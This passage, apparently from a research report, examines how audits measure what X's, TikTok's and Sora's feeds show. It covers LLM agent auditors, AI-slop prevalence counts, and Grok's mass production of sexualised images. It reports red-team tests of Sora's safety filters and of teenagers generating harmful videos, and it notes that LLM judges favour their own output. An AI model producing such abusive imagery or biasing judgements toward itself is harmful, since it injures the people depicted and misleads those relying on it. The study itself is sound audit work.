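The argument also fails for comparisons between personas, because each persona has its own prompt. GPT-4o may play a progressive more convincingly than a religious conservative, or open more threads as one than as the other. The subtraction doesn't rule out such differences as a cause of the audit's most striking result, the gap in toxic posts between left-leaning and right-leaning personas.

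Right-leaning posts already had an amplification of 30% and toxic posts 38% on the first day, when X had at most one day of reactions to learn from. GPT-4o's reactions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the overall amplification, though its choice of accounts to follow still could.

### The same comparison with real users

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts on each feed. Conservative posts were 19.9% more common on the ranked feed, close to the 23.3% the agents found for right-leaning posts. Liberal posts were 3.1% more common, while the agents' figure for left-leaning posts was slightly negative and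 not significant.

The agreement on conservative posts is encouraging, but the studies took place more than a year apart and labelled posts differently. Their results also differ on who saw the change. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share rose from 5.4% on the chronological feed to 9.3% on the ranked one, an increase of 72%. For Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, or 3%. The increases were nearly equal for left-leaning and right-leaning agents, although Morosini and colleagues calculated them as shares of all posts, not just political ones.

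Real users also changed their political views, which the agents could not do. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people had followed conservative activists whom the ranked feed showed them, and kept following them after the ranking was switched off. They add that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who had not.

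After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranking on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Comparing the ranked and chronological feeds at that point would miss part of the ranking's effect, because the ranking had already changed the chronological baseline. The agents followed almost nobody new, so the ranking barely changed their baseline, but this also meant the audit could not measure this effect.

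X may show a higher share of right-leaning posts for reasons other than their politics. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analysed the chronological and ranked feeds of 806 American users from February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility on the ranked feed, but the gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating their posts were, their verification status and whether Elon Musk replied to or reposted them. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of 376 politically balanced participants, and in the ranked feeds of 179. The data are observational, so they cannot prove that agitation caused the gain, but that explanation fits the agents' results for toxic and polarising posts.

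Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations were 58% less common on the ranked feed. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also found less news there, but suggested that ranking may make the remaining news more politically moderate. A ranked feed can therefore show more partisan posts while the news it shows is more moderate, and an audit that measured only one of these would miss part of the feed's effect.

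### Reordering real feeds

Two experiments changed X's ranking instead of switching it off. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. After a week, participants who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than those with an unchanged feed. Participants who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effects last.

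*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on X, Facebook and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months. Together, the methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. People also reported slightly worse experiences. Neither experiment could change feeds in phone apps, so the full effect of changing the ranking might be larger.

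Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's whole ranked feed had no detectable effect on feelings towards the parties. Multiplying two other figures would suggest that the ranking makes people noticeably more hostile: participants who became colder towards the other party had seen 23% more hostile posts, and the agents saw 32% more polarising posts on For You than on Following. But the experiments defined hostile posts differently and ran in different years. The ranked feed also contained more entertainment and less news, which might offset the hostile posts. An auditor who has measured exposure to generated content still has to test its effect on people with the rest of the feed in place.

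### AI judging AI-made posts

To repeat the audit on a feed of generated posts, researchers would have one AI model react to the output of another, or even to its own. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges have biases, including a preference for their own output, for longer answers and for items in certain positions. Those findings come from models grading text, so a model that plays a person scrolling through videos may behave differently. But a ranked feed could amplify the effect of even a mild preference, because the recommender would respond to each reaction by showing more posts like the one that prompted it.

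The interaction contrast would be especially vulnerable to an agent's bias toward generated posts. Suppose the true rates of harmful items per 1,000 are 2 with human-made content on a baseline feed, 3 with generated content alone, 4 with ranking alone and 10 with both. The contrast is 10 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 5. If the agent's bias raises the combined rate to 15, the contrast becomes 10, and half of it comes from the auditor's own model. The problem would not show up in the chronological feed's rates, because that feed ignores reactions. Comparing accounts with different ages or genders would not reveal it either, since all of them would share the same bias.

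The audit could also underestimate harm, because a model trained to avoid harmful material might skip the clips of thin bodies that hold a vulnerable teenager's attention, even when its prompt describes such a teenager. The recommender would then show the agent other subjects, making its feed safer than a real teenager's.

A model's judgement can differ from people's behaviour. In one of the five ranking methods that Stray and colleagues tested, a language model picked political and social posts that it predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. People who received these posts spent less time on X, while the other four methods appeared to increase it. Time spent is a crude measure of value, and the method also removed posts that people might have wanted to see, so the model may have misjudged only engagement. But an agent in an audit of a ranked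 feed has to imitate people's engagement.

Auditors can check for the bias before they open any accounts. They could show real people and several companies' models the same pairs of human-made and generated posts on matching subjects, and compare which posts each group stops for. If a model stops for the generated posts much more often than people do, the auditors can adjust its rule or choose another model.

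In some settings, an auditor would want to include the agent's taste in what is measured. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) mentions Moltbook and Chirper.ai, platforms where AI agents interact without people. If people started sending AI assistants to browse and react for them on ordinary platforms, the recommender would learn from the assistants' choices. An assistant's preference for AI-made posts would then help determine what its owner sees, and an auditor who corrected for that preference would leave a real cause of harm out of the audit.

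## Counting AI-generated videos shown to new accounts

Auditors have to identify generated items before they can find out how a feed treats them. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, which received press coverage in June 2026, tried to count these items on TikTok. Kapwing sells video-editing software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

In May 2026, the company opened a new TikTok account and scrolled through the first 500 videos on the For You feed. It classed 294 of them, or 59%, as "AI slop", a common name for low-quality AI-generated content. An earlier test, described in Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, found that 104 of the first 500 videos on a new YouTube Shorts feed, or 21%, were AI-generated.

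The company also examined 10,742 videos on TikTok's pages for popular hashtags in 20 categories. It classified 57.4% of the videos in the children's category as slop, about a third in science and education, health, and history, and less than 2% in fitness, music, and fashion. Under the hashtag #cartoonkids, three of 100 videos were made by people.

The 59% figure comes from 500 videos shown to one account, but a summary line in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) attributes it to a study of 10,742 videos. The article also attributes the YouTube figure to that study, although Kapwing collected the YouTube data seven months earlier, in October 2025. A subheading in the TikTok report puts the share for new users at one in three, without explaining the difference. Kapwing does not report which country the account was in, how long the reviewer watched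 each video or whether a second person checked the labels.

### Counts by other groups

The research group AI Forensics published a more careful count a year earlier. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok for hashtags such as #health, #history and #trump in Spain, Germany and Poland, and examined the top 30 results for each. They found AI-generated imagery in 183 of 720 results on 16 June 2025 and in 161 of 690 ten days later, about a quarter each time. On Instagram, the share was below 5%.

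Two people coded each video independently, without seeing its hashtags or any AI label. They disagreed on about 10% of a first sample and, after discussing it, on about 4% of the rest. The team studied search results rather than feeds because a feed depends heavily on what the user has watched. However, it picked the hashtags partly because AI images on those subjects had already gone viral, which probably raised the share of results with generated imagery. That share also varied widely by subject. In Poland in late June, it was more than half for one hashtag about the pope and under 3% for health hashtags.

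For the New York Times article *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, Lajka reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. Reporters played videos from popular children's channels in a private browser and then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, after a CoComelon song, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. Lajka doesn't give the share across all sessions, so this figure may be unusually high.

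Other studies begin with accounts that post generated content, so they can't show how common it is. In 2024, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied Facebook pages that posted many AI-generated images. They found that Facebook's feed sometimes recommended the images to people who did not follow the pages. In *Agentic AI Accounts* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost only generated content. To find them, the team trained a new account by watching generated videos to the end and skipping all others within five seconds. That account's feed would greatly overstate how many generated videos an ordinary user sees.

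### Prevalence and amplification

All of these counts measure prevalence, the share of items that are of a given kind. Measuring amplification requires comparing that share with a baseline, as Morosini and colleagues did when they compared X's ranked and chronological feeds. A prevalence of 59% doesn't show whether TikTok's recommender raised or lowered the share of slop. If slop made up 30% of the videos that TikTok could have shown, the recommender nearly doubled its share. If it made up 59%, the recommender had no overall effect, and if it made up 80%, the recommender cut the share by about a quarter.

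Kapwing acknowledges in its YouTube report that only Google can tell whether the 21% reflects the algorithm or the number of uploads. In its TikTok report, it suggests that "sheer saturation" may explain the 59%, since TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025. But nobody can convert that count into a share without knowing the total number of videos.

Estimates of how many videos AI services produce don't supply a baseline either. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate that the 2026 total is between 6.2 billion and 9.5 billion, mostly from figures that the companies publish. Many of these videos are never posted, and the estimate leaves out tools that edit existing footage. The hashtag pages also don't supply a baseline, because TikTok decides which videos to feature on them.

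A new TikTok account follows nobody, so it has no chronological feed of followed accounts to compare with For You. Auditors would instead need a random sample of recent uploads in the same country and language. They would also have to decide whether to count every upload equally or give more weight to videos from accounts with large audiences. The choice matters because the accounts that post most are not necessarily the ones people watch most. Among the accounts that Stanusch and colleagues monitored for a month, none of the ten with the most new posts were among the ten with the most views. If most generated uploads attract few viewers, they could make up a large share of uploads but a much smaller share of what people see.

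Prevalence also doesn't measure the rate of harm, because a video of a cat baking bread counts as much as one that promotes starvation. Almost a third of the accounts in the same study posted content that sexualised women's bodies, and some of these accounts glorified extremely thin bodies. To measure harm, an auditor has to count such posts separately.

### What one new account can show

TikTok starts new users with popular videos suited to a broad audience, taking into account the users' language and location. The first 500 videos may therefore be a reasonable test of what TikTok shows people before it knows much about them. They are weak evidence about established users, whose feeds reflect what they have watched. Someone who always skipped generated videos would probably see fewer of them than a new user does.

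One account is also a very small sample of new users. Videos shown to the same account tend to resemble each other, and with a correlation of 0.05, the value used in the earlier TikTok example, 500 of them give only about as much information as 19 independent videos. The 95% margin of error on the 59% is then 22 percentage points, compared with about 4 if the videos were independent. The 38-point gap between TikTok and YouTube would have a margin of about 28 points, so the true gap could be as small as 10. Estimating the real correlation requires comparing several accounts.

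Other audits show how much accounts can differ. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), GPT-4o, given only the videos' descriptions, judged fewer than 10% of videos harmful on most accounts, but about 14% and 25% on two of the accounts posing as young people. An auditor who had run only the 25% account would have reported a much higher rate of harmful videos than most accounts received.

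The reviewer may also have changed the feed while counting. A reviewer may watch a video longer or replay it to decide whether it is generated, and TikTok may treat either as interest. Baumann and colleagues' gaming bots, which also liked videos and followed creators, saw their feeds change after an average of 66 videos. A reviewer who lingered on suspicious videos could therefore have raised the count well before the 500th video.

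There is slight evidence that the share of generated videos changed during the YouTube test. None of the first 16 videos were generated, which would happen only about 2% of the time if each video independently had a 21% chance of being generated. Comparing the first 100 videos with the last 100 would be a simple check. To avoid the problem, auditors could run several accounts that watch every video for the same number of seconds. They could record the screens and label the videos afterwards.

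### Deciding what to count

Kapwing defines slop as "careless, low-quality content" that people generate automatically to gain views and subscriptions or to influence political opinion. A reviewer can't see a creator's motives, so the company counted videos with obvious AI-generated visuals, and low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers. The 59% is therefore neither the share of generated videos nor the share of bad ones, because this rule includes carefully made videos with obviously generated visuals and leaves out careless ones that look real.

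Stanusch and colleagues counted any video with wholly or partly generated imagery, whatever its quality, but largely ignored AI voiceovers. About a third of the generated videos in their first TikTok sample mixed AI imagery with other material. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) uses a broader definition for a survey about AI content on social media. It includes any post with images, video, text or audio that AI created or modified, even in part, so a home video with an AI-written caption counts. A low-quality compilation of real footage with an AI voiceover would count for Kapwing and in the survey, but not for Stanusch and colleagues.

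People who use the word "slop" disagree about it too. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned "AI slop". Many users pointed to visible faults, such as merged bodies or misspelt signs, while others objected to cruelty in the stories, false claims or the way platforms pushed the videos at them. Some enjoyed slop, and some defended good AI content as distinct from slop. Li and Banks define slop partly by this disagreement, calling it "audience-contested". Two coders could therefore agree that a video is AI-generated and still disagree about whether it is slop. The posts came from forums chosen for their discussion of the subject, so they don't show how common each view is among users generally.

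Auditors can avoid much of this confusion by separately recording how much of each video is AI-generated, how well it is made and whether it could do harm. For example, a polished clip of a slender woman weighing fruit might not count as slop but could still contribute to harm.

### Correcting a count for labelling errors

Even with a clear definition, coders make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of generated videos that a coder correctly labels as generated, and specificity is the share of all other videos that the coder correctly labels as not generated. The observed share combines correct labels with false alarms:

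observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose both rates are 90%. The true share on TikTok is then (0.59 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.49 ÷ 0.80, or 61%. For YouTube it is 0.11 ÷ 0.80, or 14%. The correction widens the gap between the platforms from 38 points to about 47 because the observed share is too high on YouTube and slightly too low on TikTok. Most YouTube videos are human-made, so false alarms outnumber missed videos there, while the reverse is true on TikTok.

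Other error rates give very different answers:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if 59% observed | True share if 21% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 100% | 90% | 54% | 12% |
| 70% | 100% | 84% | 30% |
| 62% | 64% | 88% | Impossible |

If the aim is to count all generated videos, the third row may be closest to Kapwing's method, because a reviewer who counts only obvious cases will wrongly flag few videos but miss many convincing generated ones.

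The last row uses error rates from an experiment with ordinary viewers. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short, silent videos each, half of them AI-generated. Participants identified 62.5% correctly. The study reports their average ability to tell the two kinds apart and their average bias towards one answer. Together, these correspond to a sensitivity of about 62% and a specificity of about 64%.

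A coder with those error rates would label 36% of human-made videos as generated. Even a feed with no generated videos would then be expected to show a share of about 36%, but the share in the YouTube count was 21%. The formula therefore gives a negative number, so those error rates are wrong for this count. Kapwing's reviewer probably had an easier task, because Xue and colleagues had screened their generated videos for realism and removed the sound.

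The two platforms may need different corrections. Generators improved between October 2025 and May 2026, so a reviewer might have caught 90% of generated videos in the YouTube test and 70% in the later TikTok test. If there were no false alarms, the true shares would be 23% on YouTube and 84% on TikTok. Error rates could also differ because the platforms carry different types of video.

Auditors can measure coders' error rates by mixing videos of known origin into the sample without telling the coders which they are. Agreement between coders doesn't measure accuracy, because two people can miss the same convincing fake. The 4% disagreement rate at AI Forensics shows that the coders applied their rules consistently, but not how often both were wrong.

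Labelling errors can also hide some of the harm of the combination. In the first example of the interaction contrast, generated and human-made items had harm rates of 15 and 4 per 1,000 on the ranked feed, and 3 and 2 on the baseline feed. Suppose half of the items on each feed are generated, and a coder sorts them with 90% sensitivity and specificity. One in ten items in each labelled group then belongs in the other. If the errors are unrelated to harm, the measured rates become 13.9 and 5.1 on the ranked feed, and 2.9 and 2.1 on the baseline feed, so the contrast falls from 10 to 8.

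### Labels, watermarks and detectors

Auditors still need coders to identify generated videos, because many have no platform label. In the second AI Forensics report, Stanusch and colleagues found that 55% of the AI accounts' posts had neither a label nor a disclosure in the caption. TikTok itself had labelled only 1.38%, and the remaining labels and disclosures came from creators. Auditors who relied on labels and disclosures with the same gaps would count only 27% of videos as generated on a feed where the true share was 60%.

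Labels are missing more often from some kinds of AI video than from others. In the earlier search results, 53% of fully generated videos had a label, compared with 17% of those that mixed generated and real imagery. Platforms also have different rules. YouTube does not require labels on animated AI videos for children, according to Lajka, and Stanusch and colleagues found that Instagram's website did not display AI labels. An auditor who compared platforms by their labels would partly be measuring these rules.

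Some generators attach Content Credentials, a record of a file's origin that follows a standard from the industry coalition C2PA. TikTok can read the record and label the video automatically. This fails if the generator never attached a record or someone removed it. A watermark, which the generator embeds in the picture or sound, can be harder to remove. But an auditor needs the right tool to read it, and a video without that watermark could still come from another generator.

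A video can also lose its creator's AI disclosure when someone copies it. Stanusch and colleagues describe a clip of an explosion that its creator had posted on YouTube as AI-made. Someone later posted it on TikTok as real footage from Iran.

Automatic detectors look for signs of generation in the video itself. AI Forensics didn't use them because it found none that worked reliably on the range of material it studied. Some did well on high-quality images, but social media videos are often blurry or combine several sources. The New York Times used a detector to check videos that its reporters had also reviewed by hand. Running a detector only on videos that reviewers already find suspicious can remove some they flagged by mistake, but it won't find the generated videos they missed.

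### TikTok's response

TikTok had begun to address complaints about AI content before Kapwing's count. In November 2025, it announced a setting that would let users see less AI-generated content, though it said many people enjoy such content. It also announced a $2 million fund for experts to create educational material about AI.

In July 2026, the month after the count appeared, TikTok announced measures against accounts that mass-produce such videos. It planned to test ways of detecting accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice and medicine, and it joined C2PA's steering committee (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). TikTok also said that low-quality AI videos were starting to crowd out original creators and that it would teach users to recognise them, according to *TikTok объявил войну "AI slop"* on the Russian gaming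 site PlayGround.ru.

Targeting accounts instead of single videos makes some sense, because 121 of the 140 different generated TikTok videos in the AI Forensics search results came from accounts whose ten latest posts were all generated. But the operators of removed accounts may come back. Stanusch and colleagues saw one account that specialised in generated disasters disappear and apparently return under a new name. The three subjects in TikTok's test also leave out children's videos, the category where Kapwing found the most slop.

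If the measures work, a repeat of Kapwing's test should find less than 59%. The drop could come from a change in how TikTok ranks generated videos or from the removal of spam accounts, which leaves fewer of those videos to show. Auditors would need to sample uploads before and after the measures took effect to distinguish these causes.

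## Sora and Grok, where one company ran both the generator and the feed

Auditors of TikTok have to work out which videos are AI-generated. On OpenAI's Sora app, every video was AI-generated, because users could post only what OpenAI's generator had made. The images that the chatbot Grok posts on X are also easy to identify, because they come from Grok's account. In both cases, one company made the generator and controlled the feed, so it could have tested the two together.

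### Four teenage accounts on Sora

The Sora app showed ten-second clips in a vertical feed, where people could like, comment on and remix them, according to *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026). OpenAI launched it on 30 September 2025. Less than two months later, the corporate accountability group Ekō announced the results of an audit in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025). Its researchers had registered four new accounts to boys and girls aged 13 and 14, according to Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*.

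The researchers used simple prompts to generate 22 videos that they judged harmful, including scenes of drug use, suggestions of self-harm and school-shooting roleplays. The app also recommended antisemitic caricatures, racist memes and violent animations to the accounts within minutes of sign-up.

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), classifiers would try to keep the whole public feed suitable for teenagers, whatever the viewer's age. One antisemitic caricature on a 13-year-old's feed shows that this filter sometimes failed, but not how often. Neither Ekō's announcement nor Futurism's report states how many clips the accounts scrolled past or what rules reviewers used to grade them.

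The time spent scrolling is also uncertain. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Sora 2*, a polemical blog post about Ekō's full report, says the harmful recommendations appeared within three hours of browsing, not within minutes. At ten seconds a clip, an account would see 30 clips in five minutes and 1,080 in three hours. One harmful clip would be about 3% of the 30 clips and 0.1% of the 1,080.

The same post gives a 61% success rate for attempts to generate harmful videos. If that is right, the 22 videos came from about 36 attempts.

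### How OpenAI tested its safeguards

OpenAI's own results look much better. Testers wrote thousands of prompts designed to produce unsafe videos, and OpenAI ran them through a version of the model that does not refuse requests. After grading the videos, it found that its filters would have blocked between 95.1% (for violence and gore) and 99.7% (for self-harm) of the unsafe ones. The filters let harmless videos through between 94.6% and 99.1% of the time.

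Both sets of results could be correct, because they use different denominators and graders. OpenAI's percentages cover only videos that its own process had graded unsafe. Ekō counted videos of teenagers smoking from bongs as harmful. If OpenAI's graders had judged such a video safe, letting it through would not have counted as a filter failure.

Even filters this good would let through some violating videos, which a ranked feed could amplify. Coignion and colleagues recorded 3.3 million public Sora videos over 54 days in early 2026, or about 61,000 a day. If users tried to post that many each day and 1% were violent enough to break the rules, filters that missed 4.9% of those would let through about 30 a day. Few people would see them in a random feed, but a recommender that favoured them could show them to a large audience.

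OpenAI said it applied stricter thresholds to the feed than to generation. Its system card gives no figure for how often harmful clips still reached the feed, or how many people saw them.

Other outsiders also tested the generator alone. NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* tested 20 false claims, including one about vaccines and cancer, and Sora made videos for all but four. The results of such tests can depend on how the tester accesses the model. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* explains that a prompt typed into the app passed through several product layers as well as the model. A tester who used only OpenAI's programming interface could not assume that the results applied to the app.

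### The feed without personalisation

OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says parents could select a non-personalised feed for their teenagers. Common Sense Media, a children's media group, lists this setting among the few controls parents had. Auditors could have used it to compare the personalised and non-personalised feeds, but Ekō's audit, as reported, did not.

An auditor could have opened 20 teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account and turned off personalisation for ten of them at random. If all 20 had followed the same behaviour rule at the same hours, a consistent difference in harmful clips between the two groups would have measured what personalisation added. Four accounts are too few because, with two on each feed, the personalised pair would have the two highest rates one time in six by chance.

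A non-personalised feed can still rank clips by engagement. OpenAI did not explain how it ordered that feed, and if it put the most popular clips first, the comparison would have missed any harm from ranking by popularity. The app also had a "Latest" page, which presumably showed new posts first and might have made a better baseline. Futurism reports that harmful clips appeared on the "For You or Latest" pages, without separating the two. A much higher rate of harmful clips on For You than on Latest would have pointed to the ranking as the cause, and similar rates to the supply of clips.

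Even a large audit of this kind could not have measured the interaction contrast, because Sora had no human-made videos. In the first example of the contrast, generated content produced 3 harmful items per 1,000 on the baseline feed and 15 on the ranked one. An auditor on Sora could have measured both rates and the difference of 12. But ranking also added 2 harmful items per 1,000 to human-made content in that example, and the auditor could not have told how much of the 12 was an effect that ranking has on any content. OpenAI could have tested this by running its recommender on human-made clips, but outsiders would have had to use another platform with a different recommender.

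Ekō therefore didn't test the generator and the feed together. The 22 videos show what the generator could make for a teenager, and the recommendations show that some harmful clips reached teenagers' feeds. To connect these results, an auditor would have had to compare the share of harmful clips among those people posted with the share among those accounts received. If the shares had been equal, better filters would have been the obvious remedy.

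### What remains of Sora

OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, so nobody can repeat the audit or add the missing comparison. The generator had already changed. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of photos of real people. By March 2026, users could turn photos of family and friends into videos if they confirmed they had consent, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

Some of the evidence survives because Sora's public feed listed each video with its prompt. *From Video Clips to Creation Trajectory* (2026) describes a dataset built from about 180,000 public records. The researchers traced remixes back to their sources and, after filtering, kept 18,451 original videos, 76,964 single edits and 8,024 longer chains of edits.

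Researchers could use these chains to look for adaptation, such as clips of exercise becoming clips of extreme thinness as people remixed them. However, the filters removed low-quality videos, so the rest are not a fair sample of what people posted. A record of posts also doesn't show which clips each user saw. If the last clips in the chains were more harmful than the first, researchers could not tell whether this happened because the feed promoted more harmful clips or because the people remixing them wanted the change.

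### Counting Grok's sexualised images

Grok did harm even without a ranked feed. In December 2025, xAI, which made Grok and owned X, let people edit images with it. A user could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and the result appeared publicly in the same thread. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from Musk's post, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many of them sexualised real women, and some sexualised children.

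The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted publicly between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with AI assistance and manual review. CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised and judged that 101 probably showed children, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. These counts scale up to about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 that probably showed children.

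With a sample of this size, the 65% estimate has a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on 101 images, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors could matter more. If reviewers mistook an adult for a child in one of every 400 images, about 50 of the 101 would be mistakes. They could also have missed some children. CCDH counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, whether or not the person had agreed to it, so the 65% is not the share of images made without consent.

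Other groups counted different things. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January, looking only for sexualised images of women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) counted people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, in 20,000 images that AI Forensics collected from the last week of December. The follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026), repeated that count two weeks later. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled Grok's public replies in February and March, and counted only cases in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made it.

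| Source | Period | What it counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |
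| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Sexualised images made on explicit request | About 3% of conversations with an image |

The two counts by AI Forensics are the easiest to compare because they use the same measure. Between the two counts, X limited image requests to paying users and then said it would stop Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing. The fall from about half to under 10% suggests that the restrictions had a large effect on X, although AI Forensics found that Grok's own app and website could still produce far more explicit images. The 3% figure uses a much narrower definition, so it is not evidence of a further fall.

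The 3% may also be slightly too low. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images from 1,436 of 51,477 conversations, possibly because users or X had deleted them. If all of those had been abusive, the share would be 5.8%. Nine of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases accounted for a fifth of those cases, so banning a few accounts could noticeably change the result.

### How many people saw the images

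People who wanted a fake sexual image of someone used to need a separate tool to make it and a website to share it. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok on X made creating and publishing the image a single act. AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them to other people's posts. A woman could therefore find an altered picture of herself directly below the photo she had shared, which would harm her even if the recommender never showed the picture to anyone.

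We don't know how much ranking added to the harm. None of the counts in the table measures how often people saw the images. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a way to estimate the share of views, rather than posts, that go to content that breaks a platform's rules. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose Grok posts 1,000 images, of which 650 are sexualised. If each sexualised image gets 50 views and each of the others gets 500, sexualised images receive 16% of the views. If the view counts are swapped, they receive 95%.

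The ranked feed could have spread the abuse in ways that a count of Grok's images would not show. Most requests to Grok were replies. If X's recommender counted those replies as engagement, a photo that attracted many abusive requests would have appeared in more feeds, where more people could add their own.

Ranking may also have increased the number of images. Conger and colleagues report that interest in Grok's image editing surged after Musk's posts on 31 December. In the 2023 data that Efstratiou and colleagues analysed, Musk's account appeared in nearly twice as many people's ranked feeds as chronological ones. If that was still true at the end of 2025, many people may have learned of the feature from a post that ranking showed them. X's head of product said on 6 January that engagement had reached a record that month, but he did not mention the images, so his statement is weak evidence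 of a link.

An audit already running on X in late December could have used the restrictions as a natural experiment. Suppose test accounts saw 12 sexualised images per 1,000 posts on the For You feed before the restrictions and 3 afterwards, while the rate on the Following feed fell from 4 to 2. The rate would have fallen by 9 on For You and by 2 on Following, a difference of 7 images per 1,000 posts. That difference would be only suggestive, because public anger also changed what people posted that month, and For You includes posts from accounts the user does not follow.

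In this example, the rates stay above zero after the restrictions because Grok was not the only source of such images. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes much further than Grok, and says that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into it. An auditor who counted only posts from Grok's account would miss images that people made with other tools and uploaded to X.

### The European investigations of X

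European regulators are examining both the generator and the recommender. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform. Those risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before launching Grok's features.

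On the same day, the Commission extended a separate investigation of X that began in December 2023. It now covers all the systemic risks of X's recommender, including the effect of its "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system", according to the statement in CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026).

If a version of Grok helps to rank posts, it might favour Grok's images, much as language models used as judges can favour their own output. An auditor could test for this by using similar accounts to post matched harmless images from Grok and another generator, then comparing how often each set appears in the For You feed.

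In early December 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) described the outcome of the Grok investigation as undecided. X had produced three annual risk reports by then, and none had assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included it, because Grok is either part of X's service or a closely related system. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

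X could argue for a narrower reading, in which a chatbot is a separate product whose risks belong in a separate assessment, but that reading is hard to apply to images that Grok posts on X itself. Separate assessments would also leave out the joint effect, since one would cover only the feed and the other only the chatbot. The Commission has similarly split its own work into two investigations, so it will have to combine evidence from both to establish how much ranking added to the reach of Grok's images.

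### When the test account can also create

Much of the method from earlier audits would work on a platform with its own generator. Auditors can still give matched accounts different ages, run them at the same time and fix how long they watch each clip. Sora also offered new things to vary. According to OpenAI, users could describe what they were in the mood for, and the recommender could draw on their ChatGPT history. An auditor could have given two groups of accounts different histories, one with many questions about dieting, and then compared how many clips of thin bodies each group received. Ekō's new accounts presumably had little or no ChatGPT history, so they may have resembled newcomers more than teenagers who used ChatGPT every day.

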